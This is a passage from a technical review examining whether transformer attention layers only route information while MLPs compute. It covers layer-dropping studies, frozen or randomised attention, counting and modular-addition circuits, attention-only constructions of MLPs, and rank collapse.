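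They also argue that a cosine close to 1 forces a layer's output towards zero. This is a mistake, because an output can be large and still point along the stream, as (5, 0) does in the example above. Their measurements don't depend on this argument, so the outputs of these layers are still small compared with the stream. But the ratio of output to stream can fall either because the output shrinks or because the stream grows, and only a shrinking output counts as muting.

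The stream does grow with depth. Men and colleagues point out that in most current models each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so the layer's output does not grow with the stream. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After L layers the stream is about √L long, so after 4 layers the next output is half as long as the stream, and after 100 it is a tenth as long. Deep layers therefore change the stream's direction less than early ones, even if their outputs are just as large. This applies equally to attention layers and MLPs, so it can explain why deep layers get low scores but not why attention layers get lower scores than MLPs.

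He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, report that attention layers are already redundant in randomly initialised models. They name three causes that limit what attention layers change:

- Attention patterns are sparse, so a head draws on few positions.
- The vectors at different positions are too similar, so mixing them adds little.
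- Attention outputs are small.

Averaging alone could produce small outputs, since the mean of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as each one.

The result for untrained models is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention layers only come to have low scores through training. An earlier paper by He and colleagues also followed one model, MAP-Neo-7B, through its training. The MLP scores rose gradually, while the attention scores were lower at every stage and changed much more slowly. At least in that model, the gap seems to widen because the MLPs come to do more. The result for untrained models also means that a low score can't be a sign that a layer specialises in routing, because an untrained attention layer neither routes nor computes anything useful.

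Saikumar and Varghese's own method of picking layers uses no text. It ranks attention layers by the size of the product of their query and key matrices. If this product is small enough, all the attention scores are close to zero and a head averages over positions almost evenly. Removing the 16 lowest-ranked attention layers lowered the LLaMA model's average accuracy from 67.8% to 66.6%, and 12 of those 16 were also among the 16 that the cosine score picked. So the attention layers that a model can spare tend to be the ones that discriminate least between positions. Since these layers do little selective routing, we learn little about what effective routing layers do by removing them.

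### Gathering first, consolidating later

Deep attention layers might matter less simply because the information has already arrived. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how long the current position goes on needing the earlier ones. They used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, and interfered with them in four ways:

- Noise: at layer k, replace the vectors at all earlier positions with random or shuffled vectors of the same length, then let the model continue.
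- Freeze: keep the vectors that the earlier positions had at layer k, and give these to every later layer.
- Swap: replace the vectors for one word with those for another word from a different prompt, such as "France" for "Italy".
- Skip: leave out attention in every layer from k upwards.

On questions about capital cities, all three models did about as well as usual when the freeze covered the top half of the layers or the noise covered the top 30%. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz started the interference lower down, accuracy usually collapsed to near chance at some layer between 8 and 25, depending on the model and the method. The swap produced a similar transition. When asked for the capital of Italy, a model answered "Paris" if "France" replaced "Italy" in the early layers, but "Rome" if the swap happened in the top third. By then, the answer no longer depended on attention from the last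 position to the name of the country.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that models work in two phases, first gathering information from earlier tokens and then consolidating it at the current one. This divides the work by depth, whereas the slogan divides it between attention and MLPs. MLPs operate in both phases, and attention could compute while it gathers information. Besides cutting out attention, the freeze discards everything the MLPs do above layer k at the earlier positions. The model can still name the capital, but it would be odd to infer from this that MLPs do no computing.

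The boundary between the phases was less clear on other tasks. When the models had to find an answer in a paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal score only if the freeze began at layer 30 or later, and Yi-6B never fully recovered from noise. On news summarization, noise clearly hurt both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

Arithmetic was the main exception. For sums such as "1+2+3=", Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics. Freezing from layer 16 did no harm, so the model had finished processing the separate numbers by the middle layers. It still had to use the resulting vectors much later, because noise was harmless only in the top 10% of the layers, and skipping the upper attention layers gave chance-level results in every case.

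Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention throughout its layers. That explanation fits the middle layers but not the last few, where replacing the earlier tokens with random vectors did little harm but skipping attention still ruined the answer. The last layers therefore can't have needed the content of the earlier tokens. They may have needed the information attention adds about the current token, or the rest of the model may fail when an output it relies on is missing.

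### Benchmarks that hide the damage

Removing whole blocks can harm a model's writing much more than its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama2-7B this way. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes, since each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

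Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the scoring method alone can change which blocks seem important. They removed blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, only the earliest blocks seemed important. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep blocks also caused substantial losses. The losses were largest in multi-step reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, removing a single block from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases, which included blocks in the middle and near the end of the model.

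*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found similar sharp drops in math and coding performance, again after removing a single block. The critical blocks were in different places in Qwen and Mistral models. Summarization suffered little in these tests, unlike in those of Men and colleagues, but these tests removed only one block at a time.

These results are for whole blocks, so they don't separate attention from MLPs. Removing attention layers alone can also cause damage that accuracy barely reflects. Without 16 attention layers, Saikumar and Varghese's LLaMA model lost only 1.2 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 5.1 to 6.9, which means it had become noticeably worse at predicting text, the task it was built for.

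The damage is clearer on longer inputs. He et al. tested a version of Llama-2-7B on sorting banking questions into 77 types, using 2,000 to 14,000 tokens of examples. Removing eight attention layers lowered its average score from 65.6 to 48.0, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 39.0. He et al. say that dropping attention layers maintains performance on this task, which is true for the first two layers removed but not for eight.

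They also give an example of how a model got a maths problem wrong. In the problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest. A Mistral model tuned for mathematics still answered correctly with ten attention layers removed. With twelve removed, it subtracted three twice instead of subtracting three and then four, and it also got the subtraction wrong. One example is weak evidence, but using the wrong number from the question is the kind of mistake one would expect from a model that can no longer retrieve the information it needs.

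### Where attention is the part that cannot go

For some uses of a language model, removing attention layers does more harm than removing MLPs, even in an architecture where MLPs had seemed more important. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, studied E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B that turns a text into a single vector for search. The intact model scored 59.1 on a measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 100. It scored 2.7 without 16 attention layers and 24.7 without 16 MLPs.

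Lei and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that the next token often depends mostly on nearby text, while a search vector has to combine information from the whole input. This is plausible, but it only concerns how much information has to move. Neither the reversal in favour of attention nor the usual ranking shows whether attention computes.

They also removed layers from Mistral-7B before training it for search, and most of the difference disappeared. The intact model scored 56.1, the one without 16 attention layers 53.7, and the one without 16 MLPs 55.3. Removal therefore measures how much a finished model depends on a layer, which can be far more than the task requires. For this reason, models trained with some parts frozen from the start are a different test. What looks redundant also depends on the goal. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared two objectives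 for choosing which blocks to remove in three model families, and found that they led to qualitatively different choices.

Hybrid models allow a sharper test because they have two kinds of layers that move information between positions. A few are ordinary attention layers, and many others pass along a running summary of fixed size. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all the ordinary attention in three hybrids. All three then scored 0% at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. Jamba, one of the hybrids, lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU. A researcher who tested it only on GLUE might have concluded that the attention layers were nearly useless.

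Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found where the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B retrieves information. They gave it a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the partner of one word, cutting the model off after each layer in turn. Its accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, an ordinary attention layer, which raised it to 67% of the way from chance to the full model's score. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks instead rose gradually with depth. With the first 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its margin over chance on retrieval and 47% on the knowledge benchmarks.

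Zeng and colleagues then removed the running-summary parts of the three layers just before layer 19, leaving their MLPs in place. The model still answered every question correctly, but layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers recovered the answer. When Zeng and colleagues instead replaced the output of these parts with their output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave that other word's partner in 99% of cases. These parts therefore determined what the normal model retrieved, even though they would count as redundant by the usual standard because removing them did not reduce accuracy. Removing the corresponding parts of the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has fewer other ways to recover the answer, cut its accuracy to 13%.

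Compensation of this kind could also affect Song and colleagues' results on retrieval. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing an early block reduced retrieval accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later one made almost no difference. They concluded that early layers do most of the retrieving. But if several later layers can each do the lookup, removing them one at a time will make all of them look unnecessary. Song and colleagues suspected that the model's strength was hiding some of the effects of removal, and they found that removing some middle blocks from the older LLaMA-1 7B did reduce accuracy.

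### From "removable" to "only routes"

Layer dropping is most informative about the layers a model can lose, but these are the wrong layers for testing the claim that attention doesn't compute. If trained attention computes anything important, it should do so in the layers the model can't lose, such as the early ones that gather information or the ones that look up an answer. Removing one of these layers stops it from moving information as well as from doing any computing, so the failure looks the same whether or not the layer computed anything.

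Fixing the attention patterns separates moving information from computing better than removing whole layers does. Heads still carry information between positions, but where they read from no longer depends on the text. The head in the earlier worked example used that dependence to compute AND. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the patterns in pretrained models with constant ones and concluded that attention was less important to these models than people had thought. But models that originally performed better lost more performance. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so this trend gives some reason to expect a larger loss in current ones.

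The comparison between attention drop and MLP drop also depends on whether one counts layers or parameters. Removing an attention layer hurts performance less than removing an MLP layer. But MLPs hold 77.8% of the parameters in Mistral-7B, according to Lei and colleagues. Removing eight MLPs takes out about 1.4 billion parameters, roughly as many as all 32 attention layers contain. Removing that many from attention would mean deleting all of it, and by the crossing claim each prediction could then depend only on the current token.

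## Does the division of labour survive when one part is frozen or redesigned?

Removing a layer shows how much a trained model depends on it. Training a new model with that layer frozen or redesigned shows whether the other layers can learn to compensate. The two tests can give different results, as they did for the Mistral-7B search models.

Freezing a layer also disrupts a network less than removing it. A frozen layer keeps its random initial weights while the rest of the network trains. A frozen MLP still applies a nonlinear function at each position, and a frozen head still mixes information across positions, so the other layers can learn to use the output.

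### Freezing attention, freezing MLPs

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, compared small Llama-style transformers with three variants:

- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key weights at their random starting values, while everything else learns.
- Frozen-MLP does the same to the MLP weights.
- MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, replaces each attention pattern with random numbers drawn once before training. The pattern is the same for every text, whatever the text contains.

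Frozen-QK fixes the matrix W_QK, while MixiT fixes the pattern A itself. The table gives accuracy for the first four tasks and log perplexity (lower is better) for the last two.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
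| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Predicting educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

On the first four tasks, a random attention pattern that ignores the text did as well as a trained one. This is good evidence for the slogan, at least on these tasks. Attention only has to combine the inputs in some way, and the trained MLPs can do the remaining computation. More heads helped MixiT on ten-digit addition and on parentheses, probably because each head mixes the positions differently, giving the MLPs more mixtures to use.

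However, a model can also solve some of these tasks with its MLPs frozen. Dong and colleagues tested an earlier design, the random transformer, in which only the token vectors and the output layer learn. It got 100% on ten-digit addition with two layers but only 24% with eight. The random layers supply enough mixing and nonlinearity for the trained parts to use, so the two-layer result doesn't show that attention and MLPs are unnecessary for addition.

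The results were different for retrieval, where each sequence listed pairs of tokens and then repeated the first token of one pair, and the model had to produce its partner. The standard model and Frozen-MLP solved this at every length tested. Frozen-QK did well until the maximum reached 40 pairs, while MixiT already had difficulty at 20. A fixed attention pattern can't work well here because the position of the answer depends on which token is repeated.

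For memorisation, Dong and colleagues used about 262,000 random associations, which a model can only learn by heart. They made the models small enough for differences in capacity to show:

| Variant | Trainable parameters | Associations learned | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
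| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs did the most damage, which is where the second half of the paper's title comes from, but it also froze half of the model's parameters. The query and key weights are only 8% of the parameters, yet freezing them lowered performance by 31 percentage points, more than twice the damage per frozen parameter. Dong and colleagues themselves conclude that MLPs and attention collaborate in memorisation, which seems a better summary than their title.

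### What Frozen-QK shows about language modelling

Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive at language modelling. If the table uses natural logarithms, its perplexity was about 12% higher than the standard model's on the educational text and 34% higher on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia gap is not small, given that Qiu and colleagues thought it worthwhile to add a gate to attention that lowered perplexity by about 4%, though their model was much larger.

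The model can work this well with random query and key weights because freezing them doesn't freeze the attention pattern. A head scores a pair of positions with x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Although W_QK is fixed, training can still adjust the token vectors, value weights and MLPs so that x_i and x_j produce useful scores.

Frozen-QK even developed induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the retrieval task, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer used the result to find the answer. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single Frozen-QK layer with enough heads can approximate a wide class of functions.

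Frozen-QK shows that a model can learn useful attention patterns without training the query and key weights, but not that the patterns are unimportant. MixiT is a better test of whether they matter, and its perplexity was 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's. Even this large gap doesn't settle whether attention computes, because a fixed pattern prevents a head both from selecting what to move and from computing through that selection. The language-modelling comparison also leaves out Frozen-MLP, so it doesn't show which half of the transformer needs training more.

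### Squeezing the MLP

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, redesigned the MLP and observed how attention changed. They trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number and write the answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones. For 593, the model reads 3, 9, 5 and should write 0, 0, 6, 0, where the last 0 is the thousands digit. Each output digit requires adding 7, adding 1 for a carry, or copying.

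Their standard, or dense, MLP had 256 neurons. The mixture-of-experts version divided these into four experts of 64 neurons, and a small router sent each token to one expert. The two versions had almost the same number of parameters, but a token in the second could use only a quarter of the neurons. Every version got all the digits right when intact. Smithline and Mascioli then set the output of either the MLP or the attention layer to zero, and averaged the results over five training runs:

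| MLP design | Neurons per token | Correct without MLP | Correct without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| Narrow, one small MLP | 64 | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Mixture of experts, trained router | 64 of 256 | 44.3% | 16.8% |
| Mixture of experts, random router | 64 of 256 | 49.1% | 15.8% |

With the MLP off, the dense model was close to guessing, while the mixture-of-experts model still got almost half the digits right. The narrow MLP shows that about 12 points of the difference come from giving each token fewer neurons. The other 21 or so seem to come from dividing the tokens among experts. The router doesn't need to have learned a sensible division, since one frozen at its random starting weights did at least as well. The gap between 44.3% and 49.1% is well within the variation between runs. Letting each token use two experts instead of one lowered the score without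 the MLP to 18.7%.

When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at its random weights, the mixture of experts learned the task perfectly, so the shift to attention isn't explained by a lack of capacity in the experts. When both parts trained together, attention took over some of the work. In the intact models, attention contributed about 60% of the score for the correct digit in the mixture-of-experts model and about 40% in the dense model.

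It is less clear that the work that moved was computation. Suppose a model always adds 7 to the ones digit (dropping any carry), adds 1 to the tens digit, copies the hundreds digit and writes 0 for the thousands. It never combines two digits, and an attention layer could do all this with fixed patterns and fixed matrices, so by the definitions used earlier it is routing with some re-encoding. Yet it would get 90.6% of the digits right over the thousand possible inputs. A score of 44.3% therefore can't show that attention was computing carries, though it does show that attention had taken over some of the work of producing the answer. We would not expect that if attention only moved information.

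The effect was much weaker on addition modulo 113. Accuracy without the MLP rose from 1.3% in the dense model to 7.5% in the mixture-of-experts model, where guessing would give 0.9%. There was almost no effect on a counting task, where the accuracies were 11.5% and 12.0% respectively. Attention's output carried a stronger signal about the count in the mixture-of-experts model, but this didn't help accuracy once the MLP was removed. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that work moves to attention only where attention can replace the MLP. They don't claim that the sizes of these effects carry over to large language models, where many layers could share the work in other ways.

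### Two ways to count

The counting task comes from *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024), which shows how attention and MLP layers can divide the work. The model reads a sequence such as A, B, D, D, B, B and must write, at each position, how often that token occurs in the whole sequence: 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. To do this, it has to compare tokens and add up the matches. Behrens and colleagues found that either attention or the MLP can do the comparing.

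In relation-based counting, attention does the counting. The sequence begins with an extra start marker, and a head compares the current token with every token in the sequence. In an idealised version, the head gives the same score to the marker and to every match, and a very low score to everything else. If n tokens match, including the current one, softmax gives the marker a weight of 1/(n + 1). In the example, this weight is 1/4 at a B and 1/2 at the A. The weight encodes the count, and the MLP needs only one neuron to read it. The head computes the count, because no single position contained it beforehand.

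A trained model with two neurons and 99.9% accuracy used a similar method. Its head attended more to different tokens than to matching ones, the reverse of the idealised version, but the attention weight on the marker still varied with the count.

In inventory-based counting, the attention pattern is the same for every sequence, and the MLP does the comparing. Suppose each possible token t has its own vector e_t, of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With a sequence of length L, attention adds the average of all the token vectors to the vector of the current token. The MLP has one neuron for each token in the alphabet, which computes

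ReLU(x · e_t − 1)

For the current token, x · e_t is 1 + n/L, so its neuron outputs n/L. For any other token, x · e_t is at most 1 and the neuron outputs zero. At a B in the example, the B neuron outputs 3/6, and multiplying by 6 recovers the count. Attention only moves and averages information here, which fits the slogan, but the MLP has to store the whole alphabet, so with 32 possible tokens it needs at least 32 neurons.

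A small design change can determine which of the two methods a model uses. Without the start marker, softmax attention can't use the relation-based method, even though it can still compare tokens. Its weights always sum to one, so a direction that every token shares has the same total weight however many matches there are. In the experiments, models without the marker got close to full accuracy only when they had more than about 32 neurons, while one or two could be enough for models with it.

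This may explain why Smithline and Mascioli saw no shift in counting. Their example sequence has no start marker, and each of their experts had 128 neurons for an alphabet of 32 tokens, so a single expert could hold the full inventory. When a model can use either method, it isn't clear which one it learns. Behrens and colleagues found signs that some models mix them.

### The clock and the pizza

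Modular addition also has two solutions, which differ in their use of multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Many of the models placed the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a has the vector (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires identities such as

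cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

The right-hand side multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Zhong and colleagues attribute this multiplication to attention, because a head multiplies its pattern by its values, and both the pattern and the values can depend on the numbers.

We can see how from a measurement in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the study that first described the algorithm. In a model trained on the same kind of task, the weight that each head gave to a closely followed

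A = 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

This formula explained 98% to 99% of the variation in each head's weight. Now drop the β term for simplicity, let the rest of the weight go to b, and let the head carry the cosine coordinate. Its output is

A cos wa + (1 − A) cos wb = ½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)²

Expanding the square gives −2α cos wa cos wb, one of the required products, plus other terms that later steps must cancel or leave unused. If the attention pattern were fixed, α would be zero and this product would disappear.

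The Pizza algorithm works with a fixed pattern. Attention merely averages the two vectors, which gives the point halfway between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies in the direction of half the required angle, or exactly opposite if the factor in front is negative. The MLP has to double the angle and remove the ambiguity. It can do both with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value: |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Setting t = w(a + b)/2 gives approximately

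|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b)

In the Clock algorithm, attention multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's. The Pizza algorithm doesn't need this multiplication, and the MLP supplies its nonlinearity.

The leftover factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| makes the Pizza easy to recognise. It is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is then near the centre and gives little indication of direction. In a model with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The model compensated for the weak signal from opposite pairs by using several circles, and it got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

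Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention pattern could depend on the input, from none to all of it. Models learned the Pizza when little of the pattern could depend on the input and the Clock when more of it could, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider models learned the Pizza over more of this range. At a width of 1,024, eight times their usual setting, they found a Pizza even with ordinary attention, after several tries. They suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number. Large language models are wider still, but a one-layer model of modular addition is weak evidence about them.

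The two algorithms also don't cover everything these models learn. Only 34% of the one-layer models arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Later papers question whether the two algorithms differ fundamentally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza models both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for combining remainders, despite their low-level differences. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines the same architectures and describes them only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas. Two models can share an abstract method and still multiply in different places, so the first paper's finding doesn't by itself refute the account of attention.

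Attention's share of the Clock is less certain. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes attention and the MLP as jointly combining the two angles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original study never explained how the MLP does its part. Smithline and Mascioli's dense models had ordinary trainable attention, but without the MLP they were barely better than guessing. Smithline and Mascioli didn't check which algorithm those models used, but attention alone was not enough to give the answer.

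In some models the division is cleaner. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies modular addition where variables can stand for the numbers. In the second layer, the QK circuit picks out the two numbers to add, and the OV circuit brings them to the position of the equals sign. The residual stream there closely resembles the sum of what the head writes for each number separately. Tests on the model's activations before and after the MLP indicate that the MLP is critical to the addition itself. MixiT's perfect score on addition modulo 599 also suggests a cleaner division, since its fixed attention patterns rule out the Clock's way of multiplying.

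### Letting MLPs mix positions

All of these models keep the usual wiring, in which an MLP receives one position at a time. In 2021, researchers at Google published two designs that drop this restriction and don't need attention to move information between positions. MLP-Mixer, an image model, alternates an MLP that acts across the patches of an image with one that acts within each patch. gMLP, which was tested on language as well as images, mixes positions with learned weights that don't depend on the input, then multiplies the result by other activations.

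Zhong and colleagues also tried plain MLPs on modular addition. When the MLP received the sum of the two input vectors, it could learn the Pizza algorithm. When it received them side by side, with one hidden layer, the results looked more like the Clock than the Pizza, though they didn't quite match either. How the inputs reach an MLP can therefore affect its algorithm as much as the presence of attention does.

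*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* contains the most direct comparison. Li and Webb trained a transformer and the plain MLP mentioned earlier, which receives the whole sequence at once, on the same abstract task. Each prompt gives three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new triple, which the model has to complete in the same pattern. Representing the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them helps a model do this for any tokens, and Li and Webb call this a symbolic mechanism.

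They tested for this by changing the model's activations rather than the prompt. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB, and added the difference between the averages to the activations on a new prompt. If the model represents roles in a general way, it should then follow the opposite pattern. Both the transformer and the MLP did so in 100% of cases, but the MLP took about 40,000 training steps to reach its top accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. In a second task, where the model had to recall which attribute belonged to which entity, both again scored 100% on a similar test.

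The comparison of training steps is only approximate, because the MLP had about 17 million parameters and the transformer 94 million. The test was also less specific for the MLP, which has no separate stream for each position. Li and Webb changed the transformer's activations at one position, but had to add the difference to the MLP's whole internal state. The result shows that the MLP represents the pattern in a way that carries over to new tokens, but not that it works like the transformer's attention heads. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP does this.

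## What can attention compute in principle without MLPs?

A plain MLP that receives a whole sequence at once can learn tasks that transformers usually solve with attention heads. In theory, attention can also perform the computations of an MLP. However, the proofs give attention extra features that ordinary models may lack, and much of the disagreement about what attention can do alone is about those features.

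### Turning a neuron into a head

In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris build one attention head for each neuron in an MLP. They start from SiLU, an activation function similar to GELU:

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A softmax over the two scores z and 0 gives the first a weight of exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1), which equals sigmoid(z). A head that divides its attention between two positions therefore computes the nonlinear part of SiLU.

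Suppose a neuron has input weights u and output weights v. It reads z = u · x from the stream vector x and writes SiLU(z) v. To reproduce it, Huben and Morris add a "bias token", an extra position whose vector is the same for every text. Each ordinary token attends only to itself, with score z, and to the bias token, with score 0. The OV circuit turns the token's own vector into z v and the bias token's vector into zero, so the head writes

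sigmoid(z) · z v + (1 − sigmoid(z)) · 0 = SiLU(z) v

With v = 1, the numbers for z = 2 and z = −1 are:

| z | Weight on itself | Weight on the bias token | Head's output | ReLU(z), for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.76 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | −0.27 | 0 |

(The proof actually gives the token a score of 0 for itself and −z for the bias token. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the weights are the same. A score multiplies two stream vectors together, so a token's score for itself would normally be quadratic in x. The bias token supplies a constant to multiply by instead.)

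This head only scales the token's own value by an amount that depends on that value. The bias token adds nothing to the output, so the head moves no information between positions. A head of this kind could replace the neuron that helped compute a AND b in the first worked example, so a head can compute without moving information.

The construction is exact for SiLU and rescaled versions of it, and approximates other functions. SiLU(1.702z)/1.702 stays within about 0.02 of GELU, and SiLU(kz)/k stays within 0.2785/k of ReLU, so a large enough k makes the error as small as desired. The construction doesn't cover SwiGLU, a common design in recent models, where each neuron multiplies the SiLU of one linear function by a second linear function. One head can't compute that product because the value it carries is linear in x.

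The construction also needs an unusual mask to stop tokens from attending to the rest of the text. Huben and Morris show how to build the mask into the QK circuit by adding position markers to the stream, but this requires a very large constant in the weights, above a billion by their estimate for GPT-2. They expect this constant to interfere with training.

The conversion's main drawback is the number of heads it requires. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and would need 49,152 more. Critics objected that this makes the conversion useless for real models, since even GPT-2 Small would go from 12 heads per layer to about 3,000. That is a serious problem for Huben and Morris's hope of interpreting MLPs with methods designed for heads, but it doesn't affect what attention can do in principle. Unlike ordinary heads, the new ones are one dimension wide and attend only to the current word, so the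 proof is not evidence that trained heads behave this way.

### An MLP as attention over fixed keys

Four years earlier, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues merged the two kinds of layer with less overhead in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). They started from the key-value form of an MLP and replaced ReLU with softmax, so that the layer averages its values as an attention head does. The layer then performs attention over "fixed" keys, which are the same for every text.

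An ordinary MLP fits this description only loosely because it uses ReLU instead of softmax. ReLU coefficients can grow without limit and don't affect each other, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. If a vector's dot products with two keys are 3 and 1, ReLU gives coefficients of 3 and 1, and softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the vector changes these to 6 and 2 for ReLU, and to 0.98 and 0.02 for softmax.

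Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the MLP layers and gave each head a set of "persistent vectors", which are learned keys and values. Each head applies a single softmax over these and the keys and values from the text. At predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, their 39-million-parameter model scored 1.01 bits per character, against 1.02 for a standard transformer of the same size (lower is better). Their 114-million-parameter model scored 0.98, the same as a transformer with 209 million.

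Without the persistent vectors, the larger model performed poorly on a similar test. Sukhbaatar and colleagues take this as evidence that feed-forward layers are important. But removing the vectors left the model with only 38 million parameters, so it may have needed more parameters of any kind.

*HyperMLP* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, treating attention as a two-layer MLP whose weights come from the context. The formulas alone don't establish that only one of the two computes.

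### Rank collapse

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves the best-known negative result, which is that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at different positions become nearly identical within a few layers. Researchers call this rank collapse because the stream, written as a matrix with one row per position, has rank 1 when its rows are identical. A collapsed model makes the same prediction at every position.

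Collapse happens because attention averages. Positions with similar vectors also have similar attention patterns, so they take nearly the same average and come out more similar than before. Let r be a measure of how far the stream is from the nearest matrix with identical rows. After L layers, the theorem guarantees that this distance is at most

c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d

H is the number of heads per layer, d is the width of the queries and keys, and β limits the size of the weights. The 3 appears because differences between positions enter a head's output three times, through the query, the key and the vectors the head averages. So each layer roughly cubes the distance. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and below 0.00000001 after three. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, which is why the paper calls the collapse "doubly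 exponential".

The theorem guarantees collapse only if r√c is below 1. With c = 1 and r = 2, for example, the bound grows instead of shrinking, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments suggest that collapse is more common than the theorem guarantees. When Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the positions quickly became alike in all three.

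Skip connections let each layer add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Nearly all transformers have them, but the theorem assumes there are none. With them, the original token vectors remain in the stream, so the positions can stay different at any depth. This is almost trivial to prove, because if every head writes zero, nothing changes. This argument shows only that collapse is avoidable, and the paper leaves a stronger guarantee as an open problem. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) has since argued that skip connections prevent the loss of rank for typical weights, though not for all.

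MLPs have a smaller role in the theorem. Adding them multiplies c by a number that measures how much they can stretch differences between positions, so MLPs that stretch them more can slow the collapse. MLPs did not seem to help in the tests on BERT and the other two models, but removing the skip connections had also given them inputs unlike those in their training. Attention seems to depend more on skip connections than on MLPs. Huben and Morris's construction has no MLPs and also depends on skip connections. Its heads write zero at the bias token's position, so without a skip connection the bias token would disappear after one layer.

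Models with both skip connections and MLPs can still collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) found that a 60-layer BERT-style model collapses before training if its skip connections are too weak, and then fails to learn. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes collapse while training 48-layer models that normalise the stream after each addition, as the original transformer did.

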